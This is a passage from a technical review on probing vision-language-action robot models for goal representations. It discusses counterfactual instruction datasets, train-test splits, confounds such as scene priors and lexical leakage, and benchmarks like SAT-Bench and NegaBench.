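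Three further conditions in those 100 scenes had no correct answer, because the instruction was just "object", was empty, or named something that wasn't there. In each condition, π0.5 reached for an object in 99 or 100 scenes and lifted one in 64 to 66. So the instruction influenced which object the arm reached for but had little influence on whether it grasped one. *ManipScope* (2026) also includes runs with an empty instruction, as well as several real instructions, in each scene, and records which object the robot displaces first. Runs with an empty instruction show what a robot does in a scene by default. They would also be useful for goal probes, because a probe that must choose among ten objects will output one even when the instruction names none.

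| Source | What changes | What stays fixed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | object to pick up | layout, robot state, sentence template, destination | 10 scenes × 6 targets; 6 real scenes × 6 targets |
| Ji and colleagues, probing set | description of the object to pick up | first frame and robot state | 256 scenes, 515 instructions |
| Fang and colleagues, LIBERO-CF | object or longer task | LIBERO layout | 50 tasks |
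| Hou and Zhao, LangGap | object, destination, spatial description or action | initial scene | 59 new tasks, 40 original |
| Zhao and colleagues, InstructMove swap test | object to pick up | scene | 100 scenes |

The choice of alternative instructions makes a large difference to the measured success rate. Three teams changed the requested object in LIBERO-Object scenes, and all of them tested π0.5. Its success rate on the new requests was 5.8% for Fang and colleagues, who used ten new tasks, 11.5% for Jiang and colleagues, who used all 50 possible substitutions, and 37.7% for Hou and Zhao, who used 22 new tasks. Differences between the fine-tuned models may explain part of the gap, but Hou and Zhao also found success rates between 0% and 80% on individual object changes. An average over a few alternatives therefore depends heavily on which ones the researchers pick, a choice Jiang and colleagues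 avoided by using every combination.

### What to hold out

A probe must face data it hasn't seen, and what counts as unseen decides what the score means.

At minimum, all frames from an episode should stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. RoboTwin-IF records 25 frames a second, and the picking demonstrations used for evaluation last 8.3 seconds on average, or about 200 frames each. Neighbouring frames are almost identical and all have the same goal label. If a researcher shuffles the frames before splitting them, nearly every test frame will have a near-copy in the training data, and the probe can score well by recognising the episode.

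Jiang and colleagues recorded one activation vector per condition at each layer, so neighbouring frames were not a concern, but their 60 conditions still overlap because six share each image and six share each sentence. A random split therefore tests new combinations of images and sentences that were already in the training data. For example, the probe may be trained on scene A with ketchup and scene B with milk, then tested on scene A with milk. Holding out whole scenes is stricter, since it tests whether the signal for "milk" carries over to a scene that was not in the training data. Objects cannot be held out in the same way, because this probe has a separate set of weights for each object and would have none for an object missing from its training data.

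Ji and colleagues' patch probe could in principle pass that last test, because it only has to separate the requested object from the others. But their folds hold out layouts, and the same kinds of object may appear in both the training and test data.

Ji and colleagues compared a robot model before and after fine-tuning on RoboTwin-IF. They took their 256 probing scenes from the fine-tuning data, so the test scenes were new to the probe but not to the fine-tuned model. They also fitted probes on all 256 scenes and applied them unchanged to 15 other scenes with 36 instructions, which they had held out for testing the robot's behaviour.

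Sentence templates get the least attention. Keeping some templates out of a probe's training data would show whether it recognises the request for milk in wording it hasn't seen. Jiang and colleagues have only one template, so they can't run this test. Ji and colleagues wrote three or four for each goal but did not split their data by template. Robot training data also have little variety in wording. Hou and Zhao cite an audit of VLA datasets in which fewer than 2% of instructions were linguistically unique.

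Test splits meant to be harder don't always give lower scores. In InstructMove, π0.5 reached the requested object in 82% of trials with familiar categories, 74% with new objects from those categories and 81% with new categories. Motus improved from 41% on familiar categories to 63% on new ones. Novelty can't explain an improvement, so the new categories were presumably easier to tell apart. Ji and colleagues had the same problem with a model they trained to mark the requested object. It succeeded in 71.8% of LIBERO-CF trials from starting positions used in that training and 79.1% from new ones, but the two groups contained different tasks. A fair comparison needs the same mix of goals in both groups.

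### What crossing leaves confounded

Even in a crossed set, the training data for a scene contains many demonstrations of one instruction and few or none of the others. When a robot fails on one of the others, it may have ignored the instruction, or it may never have learned to handle the object involved.

LangGap shows how much success can depend on whether the robot was trained to move the requested object. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot learned to move only a bowl. When Hou and Zhao asked for a ramekin or a box of cookies instead, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 160 trials. In LIBERO-Object, where the alternatives are targets in other scenes, it succeeded in 166 of 440.

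Fang and colleagues removed the original target from the CF-Spatial scenes and left the new instructions unchanged. Average success across three models rose from 20% to 40%. Lack of skill therefore explains only some of the original failures. In others, the robots could evidently do the task, but the familiar object drew them away.

In their real-world tests, Fang and colleagues gave most scenes 20 demonstrations of one task and a single demonstration of each alternative. This imbalance did far more damage when the instruction identified the object by its position. With three drinks cans, these demonstrations were nearly enough, and π0.5 went for the Sprite in all ten trials when asked for it. With three identical cups, π0.5 took the middle one, which was familiar from training, in eight of ten trials when asked for the left one.

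Of Jiang and colleagues' 60 conditions, 10 use pairings from the model's training data and 50 use new ones. Reporting a probe's accuracy separately for the two groups would show whether the goal is harder to decode when it conflicts with the scene.

Results can also be distorted when some kinds of task are more common than others. In both probing datasets, every candidate in a scene is the target equally often, but LangGap is less balanced. Of its 59 new tasks, 38 change the object, so π0.5's overall score of 21.4% mostly reflects those tasks. Weighting the four kinds of change equally lowers the score to 18.0%.

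Position is the most awkward confound, because a robot that relies on it can appear to find an object it hasn't located in the image. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLAs on LIBERO-Object and recorded where the gripper first closed. When the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object, three of the models went to the original target's position, as a scene prior predicts. π0, its variant π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly named object had been in its own training scene, although it was now somewhere else. In these cases the instruction changed the movement by prompting the model to recall a location from training.

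Zhang and colleagues then kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five models almost always went to where the requested object had been. π0.5 reached the requested object in its new position in 42 of 200 trials.

These results for π0.5 seem to conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues, who found that it mostly went for the original target after the instruction changed. One possible reason is that the original target sometimes stands in the newly named object's usual place. If the instruction changes from ketchup to milk, and the ketchup stands where the milk usually does, a grasp at the ketchup fits both accounts. Researchers can tell the two accounts apart only by recording where each object stood during training.

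Ji and colleagues checked RoboTwin-IF for simple position rules and found that neither the leftmost nor the rightmost place accounts for more than 43% of goals. This guards against a fixed preference for one side, but a model could still rely on a remembered place for each object. Preventing that requires varying position independently of the object. With six objects and six places, six arrangements are enough if they form a Latin square, in which every object occupies every place exactly once. No object would then have a usual place within the probing data. Crossing each arrangement with all six instructions gives 36 conditions, the same number as in Jiang and colleagues' real-world set.

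## How do datasets vary the complexity and abstraction of goals?

The goals in most probing datasets fit in a word or a short phrase, such as "milk" or "the white shoe". When people instruct robots, they also add conditions, put steps in order, or mention a need and leave the robot to work out the rest. A goal's complexity is the number of constraints or steps in it, and its abstraction is how indirectly the wording refers to the objects and movements involved. Harder requests often have more of both, so it helps to vary them separately. The table does this for the LIBERO-Object scene with the milk and the alphabet soup, assuming the milk is on the far left with the soup beside it.

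| | Names the object | Describes the object | States a need |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | Put the milk in the basket | Put the item on the far left in the basket | Pack something to drink |
| One object and a restriction | Put the milk in the basket without touching the soup | Put the item on the far left in the basket without touching the can beside it | Pack something to drink, but leave my lunch where it is |
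| Two steps in order | Put the milk in the basket, then the soup | Put the item on the far left in the basket, then the can beside it | Pack something to drink, then something to heat up |

The goal stays the same along each row, so the correct label for a goal probe does too. The goal grows down each column, so the label must contain more information. Identifying one target among six objects takes log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. An ordered pair of targets has 6 × 5 = 30 possibilities, so identifying it takes 4.91 bits. A word probe with separate weights for every goal would need 30 sets of weights and examples of each pair. Two probes, one for the first object and one for the second, would need only six sets each.

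Instructions can also be less abstract than those that name objects. Zhong and colleagues distinguish language plans, which describe a whole subtask, from language motions, such as "move the arm forward". A probe for a language motion would be hard to distinguish from an action probe, because the instruction describes the movement itself.

Rewording an instruction can accidentally change its goal. "Something to drink" picks out the milk here, but it would be ambiguous in another LIBERO-Object scene that also has orange juice on the table. *Robobench* (2025), a benchmark for multimodal language models that plan for robots, converts explicit instructions into implicit ones. It had 50 of the results rated from 1 to 5 on whether they sounded natural and whether the target could be inferred from the scene. The second check is especially important for a goal probe, because a label that people can't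 infer is noise.

### SAT-Bench

*STAGE* (Jin, Liang and Shen, 2026) introduces SAT-Bench, which covers an unusually wide range of goal types. Each item takes a camera image and robot state, mostly from LIBERO, and changes only the instruction, in one of seven ways.

| Change | Example or description | Correct response | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "pick up the black bowl" becomes "pick up the ramekin" | go to the new target | 600 |
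| Relation | "pick up the object to the right of the black bowl" | go to the new target | 600 in each of two versions |
| Composition | an attribute combined with a relation, or several constraints at once | go to the new target | 600 |
| Procedure | a different first step, order or procedural constraint | start with the right step | 400 |
| Invalid | a blank instruction, or a request for an absent red mug | don't act | 1,200 |
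| Negation | "do not pick up the black bowl" | don't act | 600, plus 800 in a separate test |
| Paraphrase | the same request in other words | act as before | 600 in each main LIBERO test |

The name changes across the 600 items come from only three pairs: bowl to ramekin, bowl to cookie box, and middle drawer to top drawer. In one of the two relation versions, the simulator computes the correct answer from the objects' positions. In the other, a separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, has to find the target in the image, which it did for 95.8% of items. The relational instructions can therefore usually be resolved from the picture, but this result doesn't show whether the robot model resolves them.

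To measure the effect on the robot, Jin and colleagues compared the action a under the original instruction with the action a′ under the changed one:

D(a, a′) = ‖(a − a′) ⊘ σ_a‖₂.

Each action has seven numbers, as in OpenVLA. The symbol ⊘ divides each of the seven differences by that number's usual spread, σ_a, so that a number with a wide range doesn't dominate D, the length of the resulting vector.

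Any change in wording can be expected to change the action somewhat, so Jin and colleagues computed D for paraphrases and set the threshold τ_s at the 95th percentile. Action sensitivity is the share of meaning changes with D above τ_s. The threshold is high. If all seven numbers shifted by one standard deviation, D would be √7, or 2.65, which is above OpenVLA's threshold for name changes (2.285) but below its threshold for relations (2.695). The threshold for relations is higher because paraphrases of relational instructions had larger effects.

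### What the sensitivity scores can and cannot rank

OpenVLA's action sensitivity was 6.8% for names, 7.7% for relations, 7.0% for compositional goals and 4.8% for procedural ones. These figures don't support ranking the goal types by difficulty. The threshold is set so that about 5% of paraphrases exceed it, so a model that responded to a new goal no more than to new wording would also score about 5%. The 95% confidence interval for names, 4.8% to 8.8%, includes that score. The gap between compositional and procedural goals is only about 1.5 standard errors, with 600 compositional items and 400 procedural ones. OpenVLA is so close to 5% on the simplest goals that greater complexity could hardly lower its score.

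Even with a low score, the arm's next action changed. Name changes and paraphrases moved it by similar amounts, with a median D of 1.20 for name changes and 1.07 for paraphrases. Jin and colleagues also compared the two distributions without a threshold, by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen meaning change has a larger D than a randomly chosen paraphrase. OpenVLA scored 57.3% for names and 58.3% for relations, where guessing would give 50%.

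Octo, another open robot policy, scored much higher, with 42.7% for names and 37.5% for relations. It reached 66.1% on 165 frames from BridgeData V2, a collection of real-robot recordings, but the changes in that test often replaced the whole task, so the score isn't comparable with the others. Octo's scores are high enough to drop as goals grow more complex, so it is the better candidate for testing the effect of complexity, but the compositional and procedural scores are for OpenVLA.

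Sensitivity also counts a large change in the wrong direction as a success, so a second measure checks direction. It takes the cosine between the arm's movement and the line from the gripper to each object. An action is aligned if the cosine for the requested object exceeds the cosine for the competing one by a set margin. On the relational instructions, 57.2% of Octo's actions were aligned, against 54.5% of OpenVLA's. Octo also moved towards the wrong object more often (39.3% against 28.5%), while OpenVLA more often favoured neither object. Octo's advantage in sensitivity therefore almost disappears when direction is taken into account.

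These are single actions, and a small early difference might grow over a run. But in 300 pairs of 20-step runs, a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO approached the newly requested object less often under the new instruction (69.7% of runs) than under the original one (79.7%).

### Instructions that should produce no action

For invalid and negated instructions, Jin and colleagues counted an execution as blind if D stayed below the threshold, meaning the robot did roughly what it would have done under the original command. OpenVLA blindly executed 92.7% of the 1,800 templated items: 91.0% of the blank instructions, 94.0% of the requests for absent objects and 93.2% of the negated commands. In the separate test of 800 prohibitions, Octo executed 70.2% blindly. It changed its action for 68.5% of commands to leave an object alone, but only 15.0% of those phrased with "do not".

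The measure is generous because it also counts a robot as having changed its action if it moves toward something else. Even so, both models mostly continued their original actions.

Negation matters for probes because it separates the object an instruction mentions from the object the robot should act on. A word probe that outputs "black bowl" for "do not pick up the black bowl" identifies the mentioned object but not the goal. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a better form of label by pairing each negated instruction with a set of ordinary instructions that would satisfy it and one that would violate it. For "place any food except the chips on the plate", the satisfying set contains the instructions for the hamburger and the fries, and the violating instruction is the one for the chips. A probe could then count as correct if it picks any instruction in the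 satisfying set.

The NegaBench benchmark has ten scenarios in five categories: excluded objects, excluded attributes, relative comparisons, excluded destinations and combinations of constraints. Each negated instruction is paired with an affirmative one that uses the same scene and skills, so a failure can't be blamed on the robot never having learned the task. π0.5, trained only on affirmative instructions, succeeded on 2.60% of the negated ones.

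### Labels become less certain as goals become procedural

Three annotators who were not among the authors labelled 300 randomly chosen SAT-Bench items without seeing the benchmark's labels. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.975 for the intended target, 0.916 for what the robot should decide to do, and 0.825 for whether the instruction could be carried out. For the first required subgoal, kappa was only 0.524, and the annotators' majority vote matched the benchmark's label on 77.0% of items.

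This uncertainty also affects probes trained on first-subgoal labels. A probe that always matched the annotators' majority would score 77%, and one that scored higher might be picking up the benchmark's conventions. So 77% accuracy on first subgoals and 99% on targets could both mean that the goal is fully decodable.

Some of the disagreement probably reflects tasks with more than one good first step. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) tests robots on a task that requires swapping two bowls using an empty plate, and either bowl can move first. The paper replaces sentences with temporal logic, a formal notation that states which steps must precede which. Over ten multi-step tasks, the policy that received these specifications completed 65.0% of trials, compared with 45.0% for a reference policy that received natural language. On the bowl swap, the rates were 60% and 5%. The two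 policies also appear to differ in their pretraining, so the notation may not explain the whole difference. The notation is attractive for probing because researchers can derive every permissible first step from the specification instead of guessing which one an annotator would choose.

### When a constraint does no work

A longer instruction with more constraints doesn't always describe a more complex goal. Liu, Yang and Lei (2026), in *One Word, Different Action*, tested language models on choosing objects or actions from lists based on real-robot scenes. They combined up to three constraints: an exclusion, a ban on an action and a required number of objects. Each combined instruction has matched versions with one constraint each, so researchers can check whether a model that handles each constraint alone also handles them together. Mistral-7B got 97.8% of the single-constraint items right,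 but only 61.0% of the combined items whose single-constraint versions it had answered correctly.

That matching is worth copying, but the instructions themselves are less suitable. One example, "Inspect exactly the following 2 objects: object_3 and object_4, excluding object_2", names the objects to inspect, so the exclusion adds nothing. In "Inspect all listed objects excluding object_2; do not inspect object_3", both restrictions are necessary. All four models scored higher on the first type than on the second, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 100% on the first and 5.0% on the second.

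A simple rule avoids the problem. Let S_i be the set of objects that satisfy constraint i. All k constraints together should leave exactly one object,

|S₁ ∩ ... ∩ S_k| = 1,

and dropping any one of them should leave at least two. "The red cup left of the plate" passes if the table also has a red cup on the right and a blue cup on the left. Each constraint needs its own distractor, an object that violates that constraint alone, so a scene needs at least k + 1 objects. Without those distractors, a probe may appear to decode a conjunction when the model has represented only one half of it.

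Datasets can also vary the order and number of steps. Fang and colleagues tested both in long tasks, with one familiar task and two counterfactual ones in each scene, and found that π0.5 tended to fall back on memorised action sequences. A probe dataset could pair instructions that name the same objects in opposite orders. It should also include instructions whose order of mention differs from the order of execution, such as "before you pack the soup, pack the milk". Otherwise, a probe for the first step may only detect which object is mentioned first.

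### The same goal in less direct words

*RoboIRGBench* (Akelijiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies abstraction while keeping the task as constant as possible. It rewrites 11 manipulation tasks into 40 variants whose instructions refer to something indirectly. A person might say that red cubes are their favourite and then ask for "one of them". In other variants, the robot has to work out the target by elimination, locate "the cube there", or keep track of a reference through intervening sentences.

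One version of π0.5 with a memory of earlier images succeeded in 45.8% of trials with explicit instructions. Its success rate fell to 29.8% when the instruction used a simple reference such as a pronoun, and to 16.9% when the robot had to infer the target or the number of repetitions. The last category changes complexity as well as abstraction, because "one time fewer than that" requires both subtraction and finding what "that" refers to. Akelijiang and colleagues also wrote explicit versions of the indirect instructions, changing only the indirect phrase. Success often recovered with the explicit wording, but less consistently in tasks that required inference.

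Those partners also control for length. On three tasks, the score of a model that uses a separate language model to write subgoals fell from 43.6% to 35.1% as the researchers inserted more sentences between the reference and the command. Length would also affect a word probe, since averaging over more tokens gives less weight to the few that identify the goal.

In their real-robot test, the robot had to put a roll of tape in either a green or a purple box. Both models succeeded in nine of ten trials when the instruction named the colour, and in none of ten when it identified the box by excluding the other colour. Choosing a box at random would have succeeded almost half the time. A score of zero therefore suggests that, with both models, the robot went to the box it was told to avoid, which would mean that the colour word affected its movement even though the instruction's meaning was lost.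 However, the published breakdown of errors doesn't cover this condition.

### How much detail an instruction gives

"Clean the shoes" and a list of steps for cleaning them can describe the same task in different amounts of detail. *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference granularity and separates it from abstraction, which it defines as the compression of a description. By these definitions, "tidy the room" is coarse but not abstract, while "repeat wiping until clean" is specific but abstract because it expresses many actions as a loop.

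One benchmark has 20 household tasks in a grid world. Each task has a set of small handwritten rules, each with a condition and an effect, and neighbouring rules are merged into coarser ones. A template turns each rule into a sentence, such as an instruction for an agent holding a dry rag to soak it. A planning program checked that every set of rules still leads to the goal.

Word count is a poor measure of granularity here, since the finest instructions average 40.6 words and the coarsest 33.3. Huang and colleagues compared it with the number of objects mentioned, the number of action verbs, and width, a measure from automated planning. The width of a rule is the largest number of facts that an agent must keep track of at once to get from the condition to the effect. An instruction's width is that of its widest rule:

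w(R) = max over r in R of w(r).

Fetching the rag has width 1, because only the distance to the rag matters. Carrying it to the sink has width 2, because the agent must also keep holding it, and soaking it has width 3. Cleaning the second of two shoes has width 4, because the agent must hold the rag, keep it wet, keep the first shoe clean, and reach the second. If a single instruction covers all k shoes, the width is k + 2.

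Of the four measures, only width had a negative and statistically significant correlation with success in both short and long tasks. The correlation isn't strong. In the shortest tasks it was −0.263, which accounts for about 7% of the variance in success.

When they grouped instructions by width, agents did well with fine instructions, worse with medium ones, and better again with coarse ones. Planning difficulty can't explain the recovery. Huang and colleagues attribute it to predictability. If a coarse instruction c covers several fine instructions l, then for a given image v,

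P(c | v) = Σ P(l | v),

summed over the fine instructions that c covers. The coarse instruction is therefore at least as easy to guess from the picture as any of them. A model trained to predict instructions from images had a loss of 0.078 for fine instructions and 0.047 for coarse ones. Removing the instructions cost agents trained on fine ones 36.3 percentage points of success, but cost those trained on coarse ones only 20.0.

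Here the scene prior arises again, this time from the wording. A probe might decode "clean the shoes" from any scene with dirty shoes and a rag, so coarse goals need competing tasks in the same scene even more than fine ones do. The instruction in this benchmark also updates as the agent makes progress, so the label at each step has to match the current instruction.

### Outcome and motion in verbs

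Most counterfactual datasets change the nouns in an instruction, while the verb tends to stay the same or be obvious from the scene. *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) used instructions that mix words with pictures of the objects. Replacing the words with random characters while keeping the pictures reduced one model's success on the easiest level from 82.7% to 50.8%, so the pictures were enough for it to choose the right action in about half the trials.

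A verb can specify an outcome, a way of moving, or both. "Fold" is mostly about how the cloth ends up, while "push" also says something about how the arm gets there. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, estimated the balance from 27,271 episodes of BridgeData V2 (or BridgeV2), whose instructions use 17 verbs. They trained classifiers to predict the verb from the arm's movements, from the first and last camera frames, or from both. The information that an input X gives about the verb Y is

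I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the verb beforehand, 2.717 bits, and H(Y | X) is what remains, estimated from the classifier's errors on held-out episodes.

The movements supplied 1.260 bits, the two frames 1.483 bits, and both together 1.542 bits. Of that total, 0.059 bits are found only in the movements and 0.282 only in the frames. The remaining 1.201 bits, or 78%, are available from either. "Move" and "put" account for about two thirds of the part found only in the movements.

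The estimate of 1.483 bits for the outcome is probably too high, because the classifier sees the first frame as well as the last, and a cloth on the table in the first frame already makes "fold" or "unfold" likely. A classifier given only the first frame would show how much of the estimate comes from the scene. A goal probe for verbs has the same confound, so it needs scenes where one object allows several verbs, such as a half-open drawer that the robot can either open further or close.

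### Goal types without probes

Hidden-state probes cover a narrower range of goals than behavioural tests do. Jiang and colleagues labelled only the named target and the scene, and Ji and colleagues' patch probe covers descriptions by colour, material, size and position. Jin and colleagues trained hidden-state probes on SAT-Bench's name and relation items, but tested composition, procedure, invalid requests and negation only through the robot's actions. RoboIRGBench's indirect references have also been tested only through actions. Huang and colleagues examined attention as well as behaviour, but did not train goal probes at different granularities. Li and colleagues' NegaBench paper does examine how negated instructions affect a model's internal representations. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that their instruction changes leave out ambiguity and compositional phrasing.

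The nearest precedent for multi-step goals is a small model trained on behaviour in a grid world. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that linear probes could predict an agent's current subgoal even though the training data never stated it. Probe accuracy rose from about 30% to 50% around the middle of the network. But the model had to infer those subgoals from behaviour, so the result is weak evidence on whether a written sequence of steps survives in a robot model.

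A dataset to close the gap could start from six objects in the six Latin-square arrangements described earlier. Each arrangement would have 42 goals: six single targets, 30 ordered pairs and six prohibitions. Three levels of wording, as in the columns of the table above, and four sentence templates for each would give

6 × 42 × 3 × 4 = 3,024

passes through a frozen model. The Latin square has a further advantage for descriptions. "The item on the far left" would refer to each of the six objects exactly once, so the sentence alone could not reveal the answer. Further items could use two or three constraints, each with its own distractor.

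Each instruction should have separate labels for whether there is anything to do, which objects the robot may act on first, which it may act on second, and which it must leave alone. Half the two-step instructions should mention the second object before the first. Researchers could then fit a probe for the first object on instructions that name a single target, and test it on instructions that describe an object, state a need or set a two-step goal. Success would mean that the model represents a target such as milk in a similar form however someone words the request. If the probe failed, they would need to fit a new one on the harder wording, because the goal might still be decodable in a different form.

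The four templates would also supply paraphrases for measuring action sensitivity, with a separate threshold for each goal type and level of wording. Each pass through the model yields both activations and an action, so decodability and sensitivity would be measured on the same items. Before either measurement, annotators should list every first step they consider acceptable, and the probe's test set should exclude items on which they can't agree.

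## Could the probe be reading the words or the scene instead of the goal?

The label for a goal probe comes from the instruction, which the model receives as input. If someone asks for milk and the label is "milk", a probe on the words' activations can score perfectly just by detecting the word, even if the model hasn't linked it to a carton on the table or to anything the arm could do. This problem is called lexical leakage. The scene can also leak the label, as can the time and the arm's position if the recordings come from the middle of a run.

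Training rewards a probe for using any clue that predicts the label. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, makes this point about a different use of probes, which is finding out whether a language model saw a test's questions during training. Braun proposes declaring the unwanted clues, or nuisance features, in advance and reporting only how much better the probe does than a classifier that uses those features alone:

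excess = accuracy of the probe − accuracy from nuisance features.

The baseline in this subtraction is an estimate. When Braun took its uncertainty into account, the p-value of the paper's one significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

### Probing OpenVLA for a named target

Jin and colleagues trained linear probes on OpenVLA's activations to predict the target in SAT-Bench instructions where the object name changes, such as from "black bowl" to "ramekin". The results below are from the final layer. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 180 instruction pairs and suggest that a pair counts as separated when the probe predicts both targets correctly.

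| Condition | Targets correct | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|
| Image and instruction | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Instruction only | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Image only | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Target word masked | 0.864 | 0.728 |
| Random labels | 0.283 | 0.061 |

With the full input, the probes also scored 1.000 at layers 8 and 16. A version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO gave the same results except with random labels, where the probe's target accuracy was 0.297.

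The most important result is that the probe does just as well with the instruction alone as with the picture included, so by Braun's measure the excess is zero. The perfect score shows that the name survives to the last layer, which rules out one explanation for the robot's failures. But it doesn't show that the model has connected the name to an object. Qwen2.5-VL's recovery of the new target in 100% of name changes doesn't show this either, since a text search would have done as well.

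The image-only probe scored 0.500, the highest score possible without the instruction. Both instructions in a pair come with the same image, so the probe has to give the same answer twice and can be right at most once. The score is above chance, since there are five possible targets. Always answering "black bowl" would get only 39% across the benchmark's 600 pairs. If the test set has a similar mix, the image-only probe must have distinguished the drawer scenes from the bowl scenes.

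The random-label result checks the procedure. If copies of training items had slipped into the test set, a probe could have scored well even on meaningless labels. The observed accuracy was 28.3%, not far from the 25.3% expected from guessing each label as often as it occurs. Random labels are mainly useful for testing how much a probe can memorise, which is a separate question.

With the target word masked, the probe still separated 131 of the 180 pairs. The image and the robot state are the same within a pair, so if the mask had removed every difference between the two instructions, the activations would have been identical and the probe would have separated no pairs.

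Something in the text must still have identified the target. Jin and colleagues don't say what, so any explanation is an inference. The benchmark has only three target pairs (bowl and ramekin, bowl and cookie box, and middle drawer and top drawer), so once the probe can tell from the scene which pair is involved, it has only two answers to choose between. The most likely explanation is that any consistent trace of the target word was enough to make that choice. Even the length of the gap could be enough, since "black bowl" is two words and "ramekin" is one. The timing of the masking also matters, because if Jin and colleagues removed the target word's activations after the model had run, the activations of later words would already contain information about it through attention.

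With fifty possible targets, the length of the gap would help the probe much less. Before training any probe, a researcher can also test the mask by checking that the two masked instructions in each pair are identical.

### Describing the target without naming it

In a harder version of the test, the instruction never names the target, as in "pick up the object to the right of the black bowl". The probe separated all 180 test pairs with the full input, 59.4% with the instruction only, and 65.6% when the image came from another example. The full-input result is 40.6 percentage points above the instruction-only control (95% interval roughly 33 to 48), so the picture clearly contributes something.

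But 59.4% is high for a probe that can't use the picture. Jin and colleagues' published examples suggest how it could score this well from the words alone. One pair consists of "pick up the object to the left of the ramekin", where the answer is the bowl, and "pick up the object to the right of the black bowl", where the answer is the ramekin. In each pair, the landmark in one instruction is always the answer to the other. If the landmark is the ramekin or the cookie box, the answer is the bowl, and if it is one drawer, the answer is the other drawer. Only "black bowl" leaves doubt, because the answer could be the ramekin or the cookie box.

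A rule that always picks the ramekin in that case would separate 387 of 600 pairs, or 64.5%, assuming the relation items have the same mix of pairs as the name changes. This is within the 95% intervals of both controls (52.2% to 66.7% for instruction only, and 58.3% to 72.2% for shuffled images), so their scores don't require any understanding of "left" or "right".

The full probe might not require spatial reasoning either. The landmark's name determines everything except the choice between ramekin and cookie box, and the image could determine that choice if each scene always comes with the same alternative target. In three of the simulated runs that Jin and colleagues describe, two tasks go with the ramekin and a third with the cookie box. A probe could identify the scene, match it to its usual pair, and output the member that isn't named in the instruction.

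Neither control would catch this shortcut, because using it requires both the picture and the words. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates the problem with a model that classifies pairs of sentences as agreeing, contradicting or neither. Each sentence contains a hidden code word, and only the combination of the two reveals the label. For example, A with B means agreement, and A with F means contradiction. A classifier that sees one sentence can do no better than chance, while a classifier that sees both can score 100% without understanding either. So when a control fails to predict the label, that rules out only the shortcut it tests.

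Changing only the relation in the instruction would test for the shortcut. If the ramekin is on one side of the black bowl and the cookie box is on the other, "left of the black bowl" and "right of the black bowl" refer to different objects but use the same landmark. Swapping the ramekin and the cookie box would then reverse which object each phrase refers to while keeping the wording the same.

A researcher could also train a probe on SAT-Bench's existing instructions that name the target, then test it, without retraining, on those that describe the target by its relation to a landmark. If the probe had only learned to recognise names, it would predict the landmark, which is never the target, and score close to zero.

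### The 100 pairs that "need" the image

Jin and colleagues also looked separately at the 100 of 180 relation pairs they call image-dependent, meaning that the full probe gets the pair right and at least one control, instruction-only or shuffled-image, gets it wrong. The full probe scores 1.000 on these pairs, and they take this as evidence that the text template and the dataset's regularities don't explain the result.

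The score can't support that conclusion because only pairs that the full probe got right could enter the subset, which guarantees a perfect score. The 95% interval, from 1.000 to 1.000, adds no evidence, since resampling a list of successes can only produce successes.

The label "image-dependent" is also too generous. The instruction-only control failed on 73 pairs and the shuffled-image control on 62. Together they failed on 100 different pairs, so both failed on only

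73 + 62 − 100 = 35.

At least one control solved each of the other 65 pairs. The instruction-only probe got 27 of those pairs right without the picture, but they still counted as needing the picture.

A slightly better control might solve even the 35 pairs that both controls failed on. Feng and colleagues tested this possibility on a real dataset, where researchers had labelled examples "hard" if a classifier that saw only the second sentence got them wrong. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised such a classifier's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the supposedly hard examples. People would find the extra word useless. In one example it was "camera", which apparently helped because people in photo captions tend to smile at cameras, and the second sentence described a boy crying.

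The subset is more useful for studying the robot's actions, because Jin and colleagues didn't select its pairs by what the robot did. In 6.0% of these pairs, changing the instruction changed the action more than a rewording would, compared with 9.4% of all 180 pairs. The comparison over all 180 is better evidence on whether the picture helps the probe, because nobody selected those pairs by their results.

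### Pooled instruction words

For their word probe, Jiang and colleagues used an average that includes the target's name. The probe's accuracy was close to 100% in both models, before and after fine-tuning.

That is what one should expect even if the model does nothing with the instruction. Before the first layer, the average for an instruction with target X is

h̄(X) = c + e_X / n,

where e_X is the input vector for the name, n is the number of words, and c is the contribution of the words that all the instructions share. (For simplicity, this treats each name as a single token.) Only e_X varies. Standardising the averages removes c and cancels the division by n, so dilution among the other words doesn't protect against the leak. Every instruction for milk has exactly the same vector, whatever the scene, and a linear probe can separate ten distinct vectors of this kind perfectly. Later layers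 add to this starting point, so the name should stay readable unless something cancels it.

A classifier that only counts words would also score 100% on these instructions, so the probe's advantage over it is zero. Researchers who probe language models sometimes report such a baseline. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), probes sorted prompts into six levels of mental difficulty with 90% accuracy, where chance was 16.7%. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 73%, so the wording alone could account for most of the probes' accuracy above chance.

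Researchers can also make the wording less helpful. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes for the capabilities a request demands, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes got all three labels right for 60.45% of the requests, compared with 35.91% to 38.64% for three text-only classifiers. For a robot, the equivalent would be instructions that name several objects and give the most prominence to one that isn't the target.

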